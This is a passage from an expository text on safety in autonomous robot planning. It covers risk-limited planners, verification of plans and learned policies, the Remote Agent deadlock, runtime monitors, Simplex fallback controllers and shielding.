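The largest tests involved a proposed flying taxi between two airports in Massachusetts. Ono and colleagues allowed at most a 10% chance of missing the scenic areas the passengers wanted to see and a 0.01% chance of entering a no-fly zone. Sulu, an earlier planner that ignores uncertainty, had a 23% to 37% chance of entering a no-fly zone. With p-Sulu, the chance was below 0.003% on all three routes. Ono and colleagues put the extra cost at 9.5% to 12.8%, although their own cost figures give 11.5% to 13.6%. Planning took one to seven minutes, while Sulu took a few seconds, and the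 time grew exponentially with the number of obstacles. Those planning times are acceptable before take-off but too slow for reacting to a storm in flight.

The planner checks the vehicle's position only at fixed moments, which were a minute apart in the taxi tests. In another simulation, the planned path appears to cut across an obstacle between two checks. The measured risks don't count such crossings, so they are lower than the risk to a real vehicle. Ono and colleagues cite an existing method that tightens the constraints to prevent these crossings.

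### Faster search

The linear program for a constrained Markov decision process has an unknown for every action in every state, so a realistic problem may have millions of unknowns. Most of the states don't matter because no sensible policy would reach them. In *Heuristic Search in Dual Space for Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, Trevizan, Thiébaux and colleagues presented i-dual, an algorithm that avoids most of these irrelevant states.

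The i-dual algorithm begins with a small part of the problem around the start. For states at the edge of this part, it uses a heuristic, a quick estimate of the remaining costs that is never too high. It solves the linear program for this part, adds the states just beyond the edge that the solution would reach, and repeats until the solution no longer reaches the edge. That solution is the best policy for the whole problem. In *I-Dual* (2017), Trevizan and colleagues report that the algorithm needed up to about a hundred times less time and memory than algorithms that solve the full linear program.

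Schmalz and Trevizan's newer algorithm, CARL, combines the two costs into one (scalarisation) by adding λ times the second cost to the first, where λ is the number of minutes that one collision counts as. Fast methods for ordinary planning can then solve this single-cost problem.

The hospital's two routes show how this works. If λ is below about 526, the fast route is always better, and if it is above 526, the slow route is. At about 526.3 both routes cost the equivalent of 20.5 minutes, so the planner may mix them freely, and it picks the mixture that meets the limit. To find this value, CARL looks for the λ that maximises

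(lowest combined cost at price λ) − λ · *u*

At λ = 526.3 this is 20.5 − 2.6 = 17.9, which is the average time of the best policy in the earlier table.

Schmalz and Trevizan ran CARL 30 times on each of 43 problems. It solved 1,264 of the 1,290 runs within half an hour, compared with 808 for earlier methods. On the problems that every algorithm solved in all 30 runs, CARL was ten times faster on average than its strongest competitor. In one group of problems, a program moves blocks that may explode, and the limit applies to the expected number of destroyed blocks. On one of these problems, CARL solved all 30 runs and the other algorithms solved none.

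CARL did worse when the limits were tight, which is when safety matters most. In a group of problems about a printer with unreliable parts, a later version of i-dual found the best policy in about 65 seconds when the limit on failed parts was 0.2, while CARL needed at least 600 seconds. With limits of 0.6 or higher, CARL solved every run and the later version of i-dual solved none. CARL's heuristics estimate costs without considering the limits, so they help little when a tight limit rules out most policies. A heuristic that considers the limits made CARL competitive on problems with tight limits too.

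### A limit that holds on average

Both algorithms require the costs and probabilities in advance. A robot in a new warehouse may have to learn them as it works. *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (Arief, Akarma and Irfan, 2026) presents a method for doing this while using the shortest-path search that many robots already run.

A shortest-path search adds up the costs of steps, but the probability of getting through a route without contact is a product: with a contact risk of *p* at each step, it is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself once per step. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Arief and colleagues therefore add λ · (−log(1 − *p*)) to the cost of every step, with *p* estimated from experience. After each run, the program raises λ if there was a contact and lowers it if there wasn't:

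new λ = old λ + step size · (contact − Δ)

where "contact" is 1 or 0. With a limit of 2%, a contact raises λ by 0.98 of the step size and a clean run lowers it by 0.02, so it takes about 49 clean runs to undo the effect of one contact.

The method was tested in a simulated warehouse, where the robot could drive through an area in which people pick goods or go around it. Without a limit, 30.7% of runs ended in contact. The average contact rate was 26.8% with a limit of 30% and 1.1% with a limit of 2%. The average cost rose from 22.4 to 34.0 because the robot took the longer route more often.

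Arief and colleagues state that the limit holds only on average over time. At intermediate limits, some of the simulated warehouses exceeded it. As in the hospital example, the robot switches between the short and the long route from one run to the next. Switching gave it a lower cost than the best fixed policy that met the same limit (25.5 against 29.4).

This way of learning would be hard to defend in a real warehouse, because the robot becomes more careful after it has touched someone, and a long stretch without accidents makes it more likely to take the short route through the workers again. The method may suit minor damage, such as scuffed walls or light bumps into boxes. For injuries, a designer would want to start with a high λ and limit how far the program can lower it.

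### Where the probabilities come from

A planner can guarantee a limit on the probability of failure only relative to the probabilities in its model. The p-Sulu planner assumes that errors follow a normal distribution whose spread is supplied in advance. Ono and colleagues checked their plans by drawing millions of random errors from that same distribution. This confirms the planner's mathematics, but not that wind or wheel slip behaves as the model assumes.

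Small errors in the model matter more as the limit gets tighter. Suppose the real spread of a robot's position is 25% larger than in the model. A margin meant to keep the risk at 1% then gives a real risk of 3.1%, about three times the limit. A margin meant to keep it at 0.001% gives 0.032%, 32 times the limit.

Low probabilities are also hard to check by experiment. If a robot completes 3,000 trips without a collision, an engineer can be about 95% confident that the risk per trip is below 0.1%. To be as confident that the risk is below 0.001%, the engineer would need 300,000 trips without a collision, and would have to start again if the building or the software changed significantly.

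People's behaviour is the least certain part. Ono and colleagues assume that disturbances do not depend on what the vehicle is doing, and consider this reasonable for turbulence. The assumption does not hold for patients in a corridor, because they react to the robot.

Limits are still useful despite these problems, because a planner with a rough estimate of the risk will usually choose better than one that ignores it, as the comparison with Sulu suggests. But a figure such as 0.001% should be read as a setting for the size of the margins, not a forecast of how often accidents will happen.

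### Who sets the limit

Ono and colleagues let the user set the limit. In their taxi example, the passengers choose how much risk of flying into a storm they will accept, and they are also the people who would be hurt. In a hospital, the manager who gains from faster deliveries would probably set the limit, while the patients in the corridor would bear the risk.

Researchers have not agreed on a limit for the probability of failure. Ono and colleagues used p-Sulu to plan a cargo craft's approach to the International Space Station. They took the waypoints from the Japanese space agency's real procedure but chose the required 99.5% probability of success themselves. The companies cited at the 2019 workshop on assured autonomy differed by a factor of 500 on how much more reliable self-driving cars should be than human drivers.

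The period that a limit covers matters as much as the probability it sets. The Moscow hospital robots made more than 4,500 deliveries in three months, so a limit of 0.005 collisions per delivery would have allowed them 22 collisions in that time. To keep the chance of any collision over all those deliveries below 1%, the limit for each delivery would have to be about two in a million.

A limit on the total risk also does not determine who bears it. In the ten-step example, the best division gives each narrow step 46 times the risk of an open one. If the narrow steps are next to the beds of two patients, those patients bear nearly all the risk so that the robot saves time. The hospital could prevent this by adding a separate limit for each place, but deliveries would be slower.

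### Should a planner trade harm for time?

Some people will object to this approach because they think nobody should accept injuries in exchange for speed. A limit on the probability of failure can seem to avoid that exchange, since the designer never has to say how many minutes a collision is worth.

But the limit still implies how many minutes saved are worth one extra collision. Compared with always taking the slow route, the hospital's randomising robot saves 2.1 minutes and adds 0.004 collisions per trip. That is about 526 minutes saved for each extra collision, the same value that CARL finds for λ. The planner will also generally take as much risk as the limit allows, because taking more risk can save time. Raising the limit "to be on the safe side" therefore leads to more collisions, even if nobody wanted them.

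Setting a limit does differ from setting a penalty when conditions vary between buildings. If the penalty is fixed, the risk changes from building to building, as it did when Ono and colleagues moved the obstacle and kept the penalty at 10. A fixed limit keeps the risk the same, so the penalty it implies changes instead. In a building where the slow route takes only a minute longer than the fast one, the same limit would make the robot accept an extra collision for every 53 minutes saved. A hospital that has to answer to a regulator for its accident rate may prefer the limit, while one that wants to prevent the most injuries for a given amount of delay should use the same penalty in every building.

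Anyone who rejects both can have the planner minimise risk first and use time only to choose between equally safe policies. The robot in the example would then take the slow route whatever the limit. In a larger building, it might take an hour's detour to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of a bump while a patient waited for insulin.

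## Verifying plans, domain models and planners

A constraint or risk limit protects people only if the planner enforces it and if the limit and the domain model fit the real building. Verification checks the first condition, and validation checks the second. Suppose a hospital requires that its robot never enter the kitchen. Verification can show that no plan goes through the kitchen, but discovering that the dangerous room is the laundry, where steam blinds the robot's cameras, takes validation. If the domain model has no fluent for steam, no proof from the model can reveal this danger.

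Cesta, Finzi and colleagues (2010), in *Validation and verification issues in a timeline-based planning system*, treat the plan, the domain model and the planner as separate things to check. A proof about each one has a different scope:

| Object | What a proof can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One plan | Each action can run when its turn comes, and the goal holds at the end | Whether the model is right, and whether the next plan will work |
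| Domain model | No sequence of actions in the model breaks a stated rule | Rules nobody stated, changes the model omits, and bugs in the planner |
| Planner program | Every plan it returns solves the problem it was given | Whether that was the right problem |

Planning researchers use the two words loosely. Their "plan validators" compare a plan with a domain model, which is really verification.

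### Why testing alone is not enough

Leahy and colleagues give the example of a safety requirement that a self-driving car have fewer than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. The obvious way to check this is to drive the car and count accidents.

Suppose accidents happen independently, at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of driving *T* hours without one is then e^(−λ*T*). For 95% confidence that λ is below one per million, the test must be so long that a car with exactly that rate would have at most a 5% chance of a clean record:

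e^(−*T*/1,000,000) ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *T* ≥ 1,000,000 × ln 20, or about three million hours. One car driving day and night would need 342 years. A thousand cars driving eight hours a day would need just over a year, but the test would involve everyone else on the road. Leahy and colleagues object to this method because it puts unverified systems into use for a long time while the data accumulate.

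Even a car whose true accident rate is half the limit has only a 22% chance of passing such a test, which requires three million hours without an accident. A single accident raises the required total to about 4.7 million hours. Simulated hours are cheaper, but they count only if accidents are as frequent in the simulator as on the road.

Testers can instead have a planner generate many plans and check them for errors. Cesta and colleagues point out that this can reveal errors but can't prove that there are none.

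### Checking one plan

A single plan is the easiest of the three to check. Howey, Long and Fox (2004) describe VAL, a program they first built for a planning competition, where it checked several thousand plans. VAL simulates the plan from the starting state. For each action, it tests the preconditions and, if they hold, applies the effects. After the last action, it tests whether the goal is met. A plan that passes every test is valid.

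Take the medicine delivery again, with the fire door closed at the start and a plan that forgets to open it:

| Action | Preconditions in the current state | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Load the medicine | Robot at pharmacy: true. Medicine at pharmacy: true | Medicine is on the robot |
| Drive to the ward | Robot at pharmacy: true. Fire door open: **false** | Plan fails here |
| Unload the medicine | Robot at ward: false, because the drive failed | |

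VAL can then advise the user to make "the fire door is open" true before the drive. If a precondition has many parts, the advice covers only the parts that failed, and it doesn't include which action would fix them. Adding "open the door" is enough here, but in a longer plan a new action may stop later steps from working, and in the worst case repairing the plan is as hard as planning from scratch.

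Some conditions have to hold throughout an action. Howey and colleagues used VAL to plan operations for the Mars lander Beagle 2, whose battery charge had to stay above a minimum while equipment drained it and sunlight recharged it. They illustrate the difficulty of checking such conditions with *t*⁴ − 3*t* + 1 > 0 for all times *t* between 0 and 3. The expression equals 1 at the start and 73 at the end, but about −0.44 at *t* = 0.5. If it represented the charge above the minimum, a program that checked only the start and end would approve a plan that lets the charge fall too low in between. VAL therefore has to check whether the expression reaches zero at any time in the interval.

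VAL would also accept a plan that drives the robot into a patient, because the "drive" action has no precondition about people. *SafeInferCom* (2026), which applies a formal checker to plans while a language model is still working them out, labels a plan "unsafe" if it violates an action's requirements or an explicit safety constraint. In its standard tests, the label mostly means that a precondition was violated. The checker would therefore label driving into a closed door unsafe, but it would label driving into a patient unsafe only if someone had written a rule about patients.

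### Trusting the checker

A hospital can guard against planner bugs by checking every plan before the robot moves. Cesta and colleagues consider this much easier than proving the planner itself correct. However, the checker can also have bugs, so it might let an invalid plan through.

In *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) found that VAL accepted some invalid plans. If an action required the fact (P OA OB), VAL accepted the different fact (P O AOB) in its place, which has the same letters in the same order. The standard competition problems had never exposed this bug.

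One plan checker was written in Isabelle/HOL, a system for writing proofs that a computer can check. It has been proved to accept a plan exactly when the problem is well formed and the plan is valid under a formal definition. It ran at speeds comparable to those of the plan validator VAL. Users still have to trust Isabelle itself, the definition of "valid", and the unproved code that reads the input files.

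Small differences in definitions can change whether a plan counts as valid. Suppose a plan contains the action "drive from the ward to the ward", which both adds and deletes the fact "the robot is at the ward". VAL deletes facts before adding them, so the robot is still at the ward. The formula (*s* ∪ add) \ del adds facts first, so the resulting state gives the robot no location. Two planners could both be proved sound and still differ on whether this plan is valid because, as Howey and colleagues note, such proofs are relative to their authors' definitions.

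Checking plans also doesn't help when the planner wrongly reports that there is no plan. If a bug leads it to conclude that the insulin cannot reach the ward, the checker has nothing to examine and the patient doesn't get the insulin. Abdulaziz and Lammich suggest building a verified checker for certificates of unsolvability, which are evidence that a problem has no solution.

### Checking the domain model

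An engineer can look for the modelling errors that Fox and colleagues warned about by giving a model checker the domain model and a rule such as "always (the robot is not in the kitchen)". The model checker either confirms that no sequence of actions breaks the rule or returns a sequence that does, called a counterexample.

A single search of this kind covers every plan the model allows from a given start, but it may take too long. A model with *n* true-or-false fluents has up to 2ⁿ states, which is 64 for the six fluents of the medicine delivery and more than a billion for thirty. Cesta and colleagues say that model checkers can typically handle only domains of moderate size. They applied two of them to the model behind MrSPOCK, a planner for the European Space Agency's Mars Express spacecraft. An engineer can check in that model, for example, that the spacecraft always transmits to Earth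 at some point after making scientific observations.

Many counterexamples are useless. *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties* (Shrinah and Eder, 2018) gives the example of a microwave oven that goes into an error state if someone starts it with the door open. A model checker will report this sequence, but a planner whose goal is hot food will close the door first, because the oven doesn't heat anything with the door open. A designer who tries to eliminate every such counterexample may restrict the model so much that it blocks plans people need, or may overlook a real danger among the false alarms.

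Shrinah and Eder therefore count a counterexample as valid only if it breaks the safety rule, achieves the goal, and contains no shorter sequence that would achieve the goal by itself. If *p* is the safety rule and *g* the goal, they ask the model checker to confirm

not (eventually (not *p*) and eventually *g*)

They also block every action once the goal holds, since a planner would stop there.

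Their main example is a diver who has to photograph a site in an underwater cave. Each swim and each photograph uses up one oxygen tank, and the diver can carry four. The safety rule is that the diver must never be at an underwater location away from the entrance without a full tank in reach. They ran the check in four versions:

| What the model checker looked for | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| The diver runs out of oxygen | Prepare one tank, enter the water, swim to the site |
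| The diver runs out of oxygen and the photo gets taken | Prepare two tanks, enter, swim to the site, take the photo |
| The same, and the diver gets back to the surface | Prepare four tanks, enter, swim to the site, take the photo, swim back, surface, enter again, swim to the site |
| The same, but no action may follow once the goal holds | None |

Shrinah and Eder dismiss the second counterexample because every legal goal in this domain includes the diver's return. But real users may leave the return out of their goal, and a planner given only the goal of getting the photo could produce this plan.

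A clean result applies only to one combination of domain model, goal and starting state. If a new order arrives while the diver is underwater, the goal and starting state have both changed, so engineers need to run the check again.

The guarantee also covers only planners that never include unnecessary steps. It depends on the translation from the planning language into the model checker's language, which Shrinah and Eder did not verify. They expect many applications to have few enough kinds of goal that engineers could check every kind.

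### Checking learned policies

A neural network that chooses actions has no list of preconditions to inspect. In *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann deal with this by grouping states. One group might contain every state in which a robot is less than two metres from the stairs and has less than 20% of its charge left. For each pair of groups, a solver checks whether the network could choose an action that leads from some state in one to some state in the other. If no chain of such steps connects a starting state to an unsafe one, the policy is safe.

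A chain that does reach an unsafe group may be a false alarm, because one step may end in a different state from the one where the next step begins. If so, the program divides the groups more finely and tries again. In the experiments, this was the only method that proved any policy safe, although a leading general-purpose model checker was sometimes better at finding unsafe paths. The test problems were small, such as the 8-puzzle, whose eight sliding tiles have 362,880 possible arrangements. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann) later extended the method to probabilistic verification.

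The networks also have to be small. Because robot foundation models are far too large for existing tools to verify, *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) leaves the final choice of action to a separate module with two layers of 32 units each, which the tools can verify.

Many tools check only one decision at a time. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) gives the example of checking that a robot never chooses "forward" when an obstacle is directly ahead, even if its sensor readings are slightly off. A robot could obey this rule at every step and still drive into a dead end where it has no safe action left.

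*Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (Schmalz and Jain, 2026) deals with a way of testing policies that looks further ahead. A state is safe if some policy starting there is certain to avoid failure. A fault is a decision that can lead from a safe state to an unsafe one. If a robot drives onto a wet ramp and then cannot avoid sliding into a stairwell, the fault was driving onto the ramp. Developers can use such faults to repair the policy.

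Deciding whether a state is safe can be slow. Schmalz and Jain proved that an earlier algorithm, which usually works well, can take exponential time. In the family of problems they constructed, it follows more than a million paths on a task with only 42 states. Their algorithm avoids the exponential worst case by starting from an existing policy and changing it only where it finds unsafe states. The tests check for faults only along the paths they examine, so they don't prove that the whole policy is safe.

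### From the parts to the whole robot

Leahy and colleagues describe several obstacles to verifying a complete autonomous system. One is that people expect "reasonable" behaviour but cannot easily write it down. A human porter who meets a distressed family in a corridor will wait or go another way. A robot given the rule "wait while people are blocking the corridor" would also wait for two colleagues having a long chat. Designers used to settle legal and ethical questions before a system went into use, but an autonomous system's compliance depends on the decisions it makes during use. Leahy and colleagues warn that existing specification languages may be unable to express some of the resulting requirements.

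Another obstacle is that a safety claim usually covers perception, decision and action. Suppose engineers prove that a robot always brakes in time when its perception system reports a person, and tests show that the system detects 99.9% of people. Even if the proof is correct, the robot will fail to brake for one person in a thousand, or one every five days if it meets 200 people a day. The tests may also have included only people standing up, so the 99.9% may not hold for a patient lying on a hospital floor.

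Engineers also cannot model conditions they haven't thought of. The robot itself can cause some of these, for instance if staff begin to leave trolleys in a side passage to keep them out of its way. Monitors and a defined operating envelope can catch some departures from what the designers assumed. Leahy and colleagues would like a system to detect when changes have weakened its original verification and warn its users, or even to run new simulations and update the verification itself. Engineers would also have to verify the program that does this.

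### Proofs about models and the real world

The main objection to formal verification is that a proof applies only to a model, which may not match the real world. The requirements may also be wrong. If Leveson's account of software accidents is right, proving that the software met its requirements would have prevented few of those accidents.

Defenders of verification can reply that engineers can at least use a proof's assumptions to decide what to check next. If the proof that a robot stops in time assumes a dry floor, they can measure how far it slides on a wet one. Test results depend on assumptions too, but these are often harder to identify. A hospital could learn little about how a system would behave in its corridors from three million hours of testing on highways, and nobody has a complete list of the differences between the two settings.

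Engineers can also compare a proof with evidence from other methods. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a project on a robotic arm that grasps space debris. Researchers formalised 20 requirements and combined proofs with monitors, simulations and a physical test rig. The monitors detected faults that the researchers had deliberately introduced, and the physical tests revealed gaps in requirements that had seemed satisfactory in simulation. In another project, on a robot that hands table legs to a person, researchers used proofs, simulations and physical experiments to correct each other's results.

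This reply is convincing for assumptions that someone has written down and can test, but weaker for conditions missing from the proof, the simulator and the laboratory. If a hospital has proved that its robot brakes for everyone it detects, it should therefore spend its testing time on people the robot might miss, such as a child behind a trolley or a patient who has fallen.

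## Keeping a plan safe while it is carried out

A machine can fail while carrying out a correct plan. This happened to NASA's Remote Agent in May 1999, about 20 hours after it took control of the spacecraft Deep Space 1. Its onboard planner had produced a correct plan, and the spacecraft was working properly. The fault was in the executive, the software that starts and stops the plan's tasks. Two years earlier, researchers had found the same kind of fault in another part of the executive.

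### The Remote Agent

*Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes both episodes. In April and May 1997 they checked some of the executive's core services with SPIN, a model checker for programs that run several tasks at once. These tasks can interfere with each other, for instance when one needs the camera on and another tries to turn it off, so each task locks the conditions it depends on. If a locked condition fails anyway, a background program should detect this and interrupt the tasks that rely on it.

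SPIN cannot read Lisp, the language the executive is written in, so the researchers rewrote about 3,000 lines of code as a 500-line model. The modelling took about 12 person-weeks and the checking about one week more. They used SPIN to check whether every task releases its locks before it ends, and whether tasks that rely on a failed condition always stop eventually. A typical search covered between 3,000 and 200,000 states and took at most 20 seconds. They found five errors. Four could break one of the two rules, and the fifth only made the program do some work twice. The executive's programmers said they would probably not have found these errors otherwise.

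One of the errors was a short gap between two steps of the background program. The program checks whether anything has changed since its last check and, if not, sleeps until the next change. If a change arrives between these two steps, the program misses it and sleeps anyway.

The flight experiment stopped because of the same gap in a different part of the executive. Two tasks, here called A and B, took turns waking each other:

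1. A checks for new signals from B and finds none.
2. Before A goes to sleep, the computer switches to B.
3. B sends a signal, which would wake A if A were asleep.
4. B goes to sleep until A replies.
5. A continues from where it left off and goes to sleep until B's next signal.

Each task is now waiting for a signal that only the other can send, which is called a deadlock. The remedy is to combine the check and the sleep into a single step that nothing can interrupt.

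The Remote Agent took control at 11:04 a.m. on 17 May. At about 7:00 the next morning, the ground team realised that the agent had not stopped the ion engine as expected. According to Nayak and colleagues, the team stopped the experiment, found the cause of the deadlock by late afternoon and wrote a correction. The mission's managers declined to send the correction to the spacecraft because nobody had tested it enough. They approved a new six-hour run with the faulty code, since the deadlock had never occurred on the ground. That was weak evidence, because the same ground tests had failed to reveal the error, but the team also prepared a procedure in case the deadlock happened again. The second run finished without a deadlock.

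The error had not appeared in more than 300 hours of testing on a ground copy of the flight system. By the calculation used earlier for self-driving cars, this gives 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below about 0.01 per hour. At that rate, the chance of a failure in 20 hours is 18%. The tests also probably did not match the flight exactly, because the order in which tasks run is very sensitive to what else the computer is doing.

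A model checker searches every order of events that its model allows, so it could have found the error before launch. According to Havelund and colleagues, nobody used one on this part of the executive because their 1997 project, which was meant to evaluate the method, lacked the resources to check the whole program, and because the programmers wrote the faulty part after the project ended.

After the failure, the same group spent a weekend trying to find the error without knowing where it was. On Friday and Saturday, some of them picked out about 700 suspicious lines of code, and by Sunday the others had found the deadlock with a model checker. The result is less impressive because several of them recognised the pattern from 1997. An unfamiliar error could have taken much longer to find.

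### From a requirement to an alarm

A runtime monitor is a program that watches a running system and reports when the system violates a stated property. It examines only the run in progress, so it doesn't have to search every possible state. Engineers can use one on a program that is too large to verify, or whose code they cannot see.

In *Runtime Verification of the ARIAC competition*, Ferrando, Kootbally and colleagues built a monitor for a contest in which robots collect parts in a simulated warehouse. The score depended on how quickly and accurately a robot filled its orders, so a robot could hit a worker and still win. They took their requirement from an international specification for robots that work near people, under which a robot must always keep a minimum distance from a person. That distance depends on how fast both are moving and how quickly the robot can stop. With their settings,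 a robot moving at 1 metre per second must stay 7.6 metres away from a person walking at 1.6 metres per second.

The simulator did not publish these speeds and distances, so the researchers added a program that sends them out 100 times a second. The monitor checks each set of values against the rule and logs an error if the distance is too short. In a trial with a sample robot that was about to hit a worker, the monitor logged the violation. The researchers had designed it only to report, so it could not stop the robot.

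A rule about distance is easy to monitor because a single snapshot can show a violation. A deadlock is harder to detect because nothing happens. A monitor can report a violation of an "eventually" rule, such as "eventually the engine stops", only if the designer adds a deadline, for example five minutes after the planned time. On Deep Space 1, people on the ground detected a deadlock when they saw that an expected command was missing.

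In the space debris project, a robotic arm had to grip a used rocket motor and pull it closer. Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal*, wrote monitors for eight of their requirements and ran them on log files after each trial. In one trial they deliberately set the grip force to 40 newtons instead of the required 180. The motor slipped out, and the monitors for grip force and pulling distance both reported violations.

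Those two monitors also reported violations in physical trials without introduced faults. The simulated gripper had met the 180-newton requirement, but the real gripper could not always reach 180 newtons, which was its maximum. A safety mode also kept the real arm from pulling the motor as far as required. The researchers changed the requirements to fit the hardware, accepting any gripping force from 100 to 180 newtons and reducing the minimum pull by a third.

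An alarm shows only that the system's behaviour doesn't match the requirement, and here the requirement was wrong. The researchers based the new force range on experiments, which is a good reason to change a requirement. But a team that is behind schedule could also change a requirement just to silence a justified alarm, so someone independent of the team should approve such changes.

### Switching to a trusted controller

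One long-established way to respond to an alarm is the Simplex architecture, developed by the computer scientist Lui Sha. It lets engineers use a complex program they cannot verify by pairing it with a simple one they trust.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with two programs that sort lists. Engineers have proved the slow one correct but cannot verify the fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the list but not add, delete or alter any items, then check that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, they use the slow program. The combined system always sorts correctly, however unreliable the fast program is.

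A robot can't check a movement afterwards and take it back, so Simplex checks the state that each command would lead to. A decision module sits between the complex controller and the trusted one. Let *R* be the set of states from which the trusted controller is certain to keep the machine safe. The decision module accepts a command from the complex controller only if

every state the machine could reach before the next check is in *R*

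Otherwise the trusted controller takes over.

Suppose a hospital robot drives at 2 metres per second, its brakes slow it by 1 metre per second every second, and the decision module checks every 0.1 seconds. The trusted controller simply brakes. From speed *v* with deceleration *a*, the robot needs *v*²/2*a* to stop, which is 2 metres here. It also covers 0.2 metres before the next check, so the complex controller may continue only if the way ahead is clear for at least 2.2 metres. As the robot approaches a parked trolley, the checks go like this:

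| Distance to the trolley | Distance at the next check if the robot keeps going | Could it still stop then? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.45 m | 2.25 m | Yes | Complex controller continues |
| 2.25 m | 2.05 m | Yes | Complex controller continues |
| 2.05 m | 1.85 m | No | Brake now |

The robot stops 5 centimetres short of the trolley. If the decision module had waited for one more check, the robot could not have avoided a collision, even though the trolley was still almost 2 metres away.

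Sha's main real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated, while its backup uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within conditions the backup can handle.

The trusted part must run on time, and faults in the complex part must not be able to corrupt it. A backup inside the Remote Agent's executive might have become stuck along with the rest of it. Deep Space 1's protection was outside the Remote Agent. A single command, from the ground or from the spacecraft's own fault protection, could disable the Remote Agent completely.

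Engineers need to calculate *R* accurately. If their estimate is too large, the trusted controller takes over too late, while too small an estimate makes it take over unnecessarily, and the machine loses much of the benefit of the better controller. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that calculates safe regions in advance for different conditions and combines them while the robot is moving. The method also lets the decision module choose among several trusted controllers.

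They tested this in simulation and on a real wheeled robot that follows a path. The robot stayed safe when they introduced faults and when it used a controller trained to imitate demonstrations. The decision module took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the time between commands. "Safe" here means that the robot stays close enough to its path and points in roughly the right direction, so the method would not protect someone who stepped onto the path.

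Simplex has become attractive for learned controllers because engineers cannot fully verify them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends it as a practical addition to testing and verification. Engineers still have to design the switching rule separately for each system, as *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) points out. Verifying the trusted controller can also be difficult, and *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) explores a version in which engineers do not have to verify it in advance.

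### Blocking an action before it happens

Shielding blocks individual unsafe actions and leaves the original program in control, so a robot that could steer round a trolley doesn't have to brake for it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) developed a version for programs that learn by trial and error, which might otherwise do harm while learning.

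Engineers compute the shield in advance from a safety rule and a simplified model of the surroundings. As in the earlier method for keeping a robot off a wet ramp, the computation rules out every state from which the surroundings could force the machine into a forbidden one. The shield then blocks every action that might lead to one of these states. The computation has to extend many steps ahead, because a car heading for a cliff must begin to brake long before it reaches the edge.

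In Alshiekh and colleagues' example, a program learns to run a 100-litre hot-water tank with as little energy as possible. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the inflow valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres per second, so opening it at 94 litres could add 6 litres and fill the tank if nobody is drawing water. The shield therefore stops the program from opening the valve whenever the level is above 93 litres. It also opens the valve when the level gets too low, and otherwise lets the program work out how to use the least energy.

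A shield can give the program a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can check each action the program chooses and replace the unsafe ones. The second method works with a finished program without changing it. However, a program that trains with this kind of shield may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, because the shield always replaces them. The shield then has to stay in place after training.

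These shields, like the strict prohibitions discussed earlier, ignore how likely harm is, so they might block every action in a busy corridor. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) is part of the research on shields that limit the probability of harm instead. Such shields need reliable probabilities, so the difficulty of predicting how patients will behave matters here too.

### When stopping is dangerous

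Stopping is a popular fallback because brakes are simple and engineers can test them thoroughly. It works well in an empty corridor. A similar fallback works for another of Sha's examples, a pump that gives a patient more morphine at the press of a button. If the pump doesn't give the extra dose, the patient may be in pain but will not die of an overdose. But stopping may do more harm than carrying on when someone urgently needs insulin, as in the earlier example.

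A machine can keep running after the software that controls it stops. When the Remote Agent's executive got stuck, the ion engine kept thrusting because it had received no command to stop. The mission called for only about 12 hours of thrust, to keep the spacecraft on course for an asteroid encounter that July. The ground team saw no immediate danger, but the engine could have spoiled the encounter if it had run for long enough. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes the designers' intended fallback, which was to keep the spacecraft idle in a safe configuration while the planner made a new plan. That fallback depended on the executive, so it did not help when the executive itself failed.

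Some machines have no safe way to stop where they are. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* includes a project on drones that inspect underground mines, where satellite navigation does not work. If a drone loses its signal, it cannot switch off its motors in mid-air, and it can hover only until its battery runs out. It has to fly back the way it came and land without hitting the mine's walls or equipment, since a collision could at worst cause a fire or an explosion. This requires navigation and perhaps obstacle detection, which are among the drone's most complicated functions. The Simplex principle assumes that the fallback is much simpler than the controller it replaces, which is hardly true here.

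For such machines, *R* should contain the states from which the trusted controller can bring the machine to a place where stopping does no harm. This limits what the complex controller may do well before the machine reaches a place where it must not stop. If a hospital forbids its robot to stand in a fire doorway, the robot should enter only if there is space to leave on the other side, even if it has room to brake. A driver should likewise not enter a level crossing until there is room beyond it.

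Even this rule can fail if, after the robot has entered the space, somebody steps into it and a trolley blocks the way back. The robot then has no good option, so someone has to rank the bad ones in advance. Waiting in the doorway is clearly better than pushing past the person, except perhaps during a fire. Leahy and colleagues note that there has been less research on what counts as reasonable behaviour once the desired behaviour is impossible.

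### Leaving the operating envelope without noticing

A fallback is useful only if something triggers it in time. In the earlier example, the hospital robot's worn brakes mean it needs 3 metres to stop instead of 2. If nobody has updated the decision module, the robot still brakes only when it is 2.05 metres from the trolley, and hits the trolley at about 1.1 metres per second. The decision module follows its rule correctly throughout, but raises no alarm before the last moment because it checks the robot's speed and distance and not how well the brakes work.

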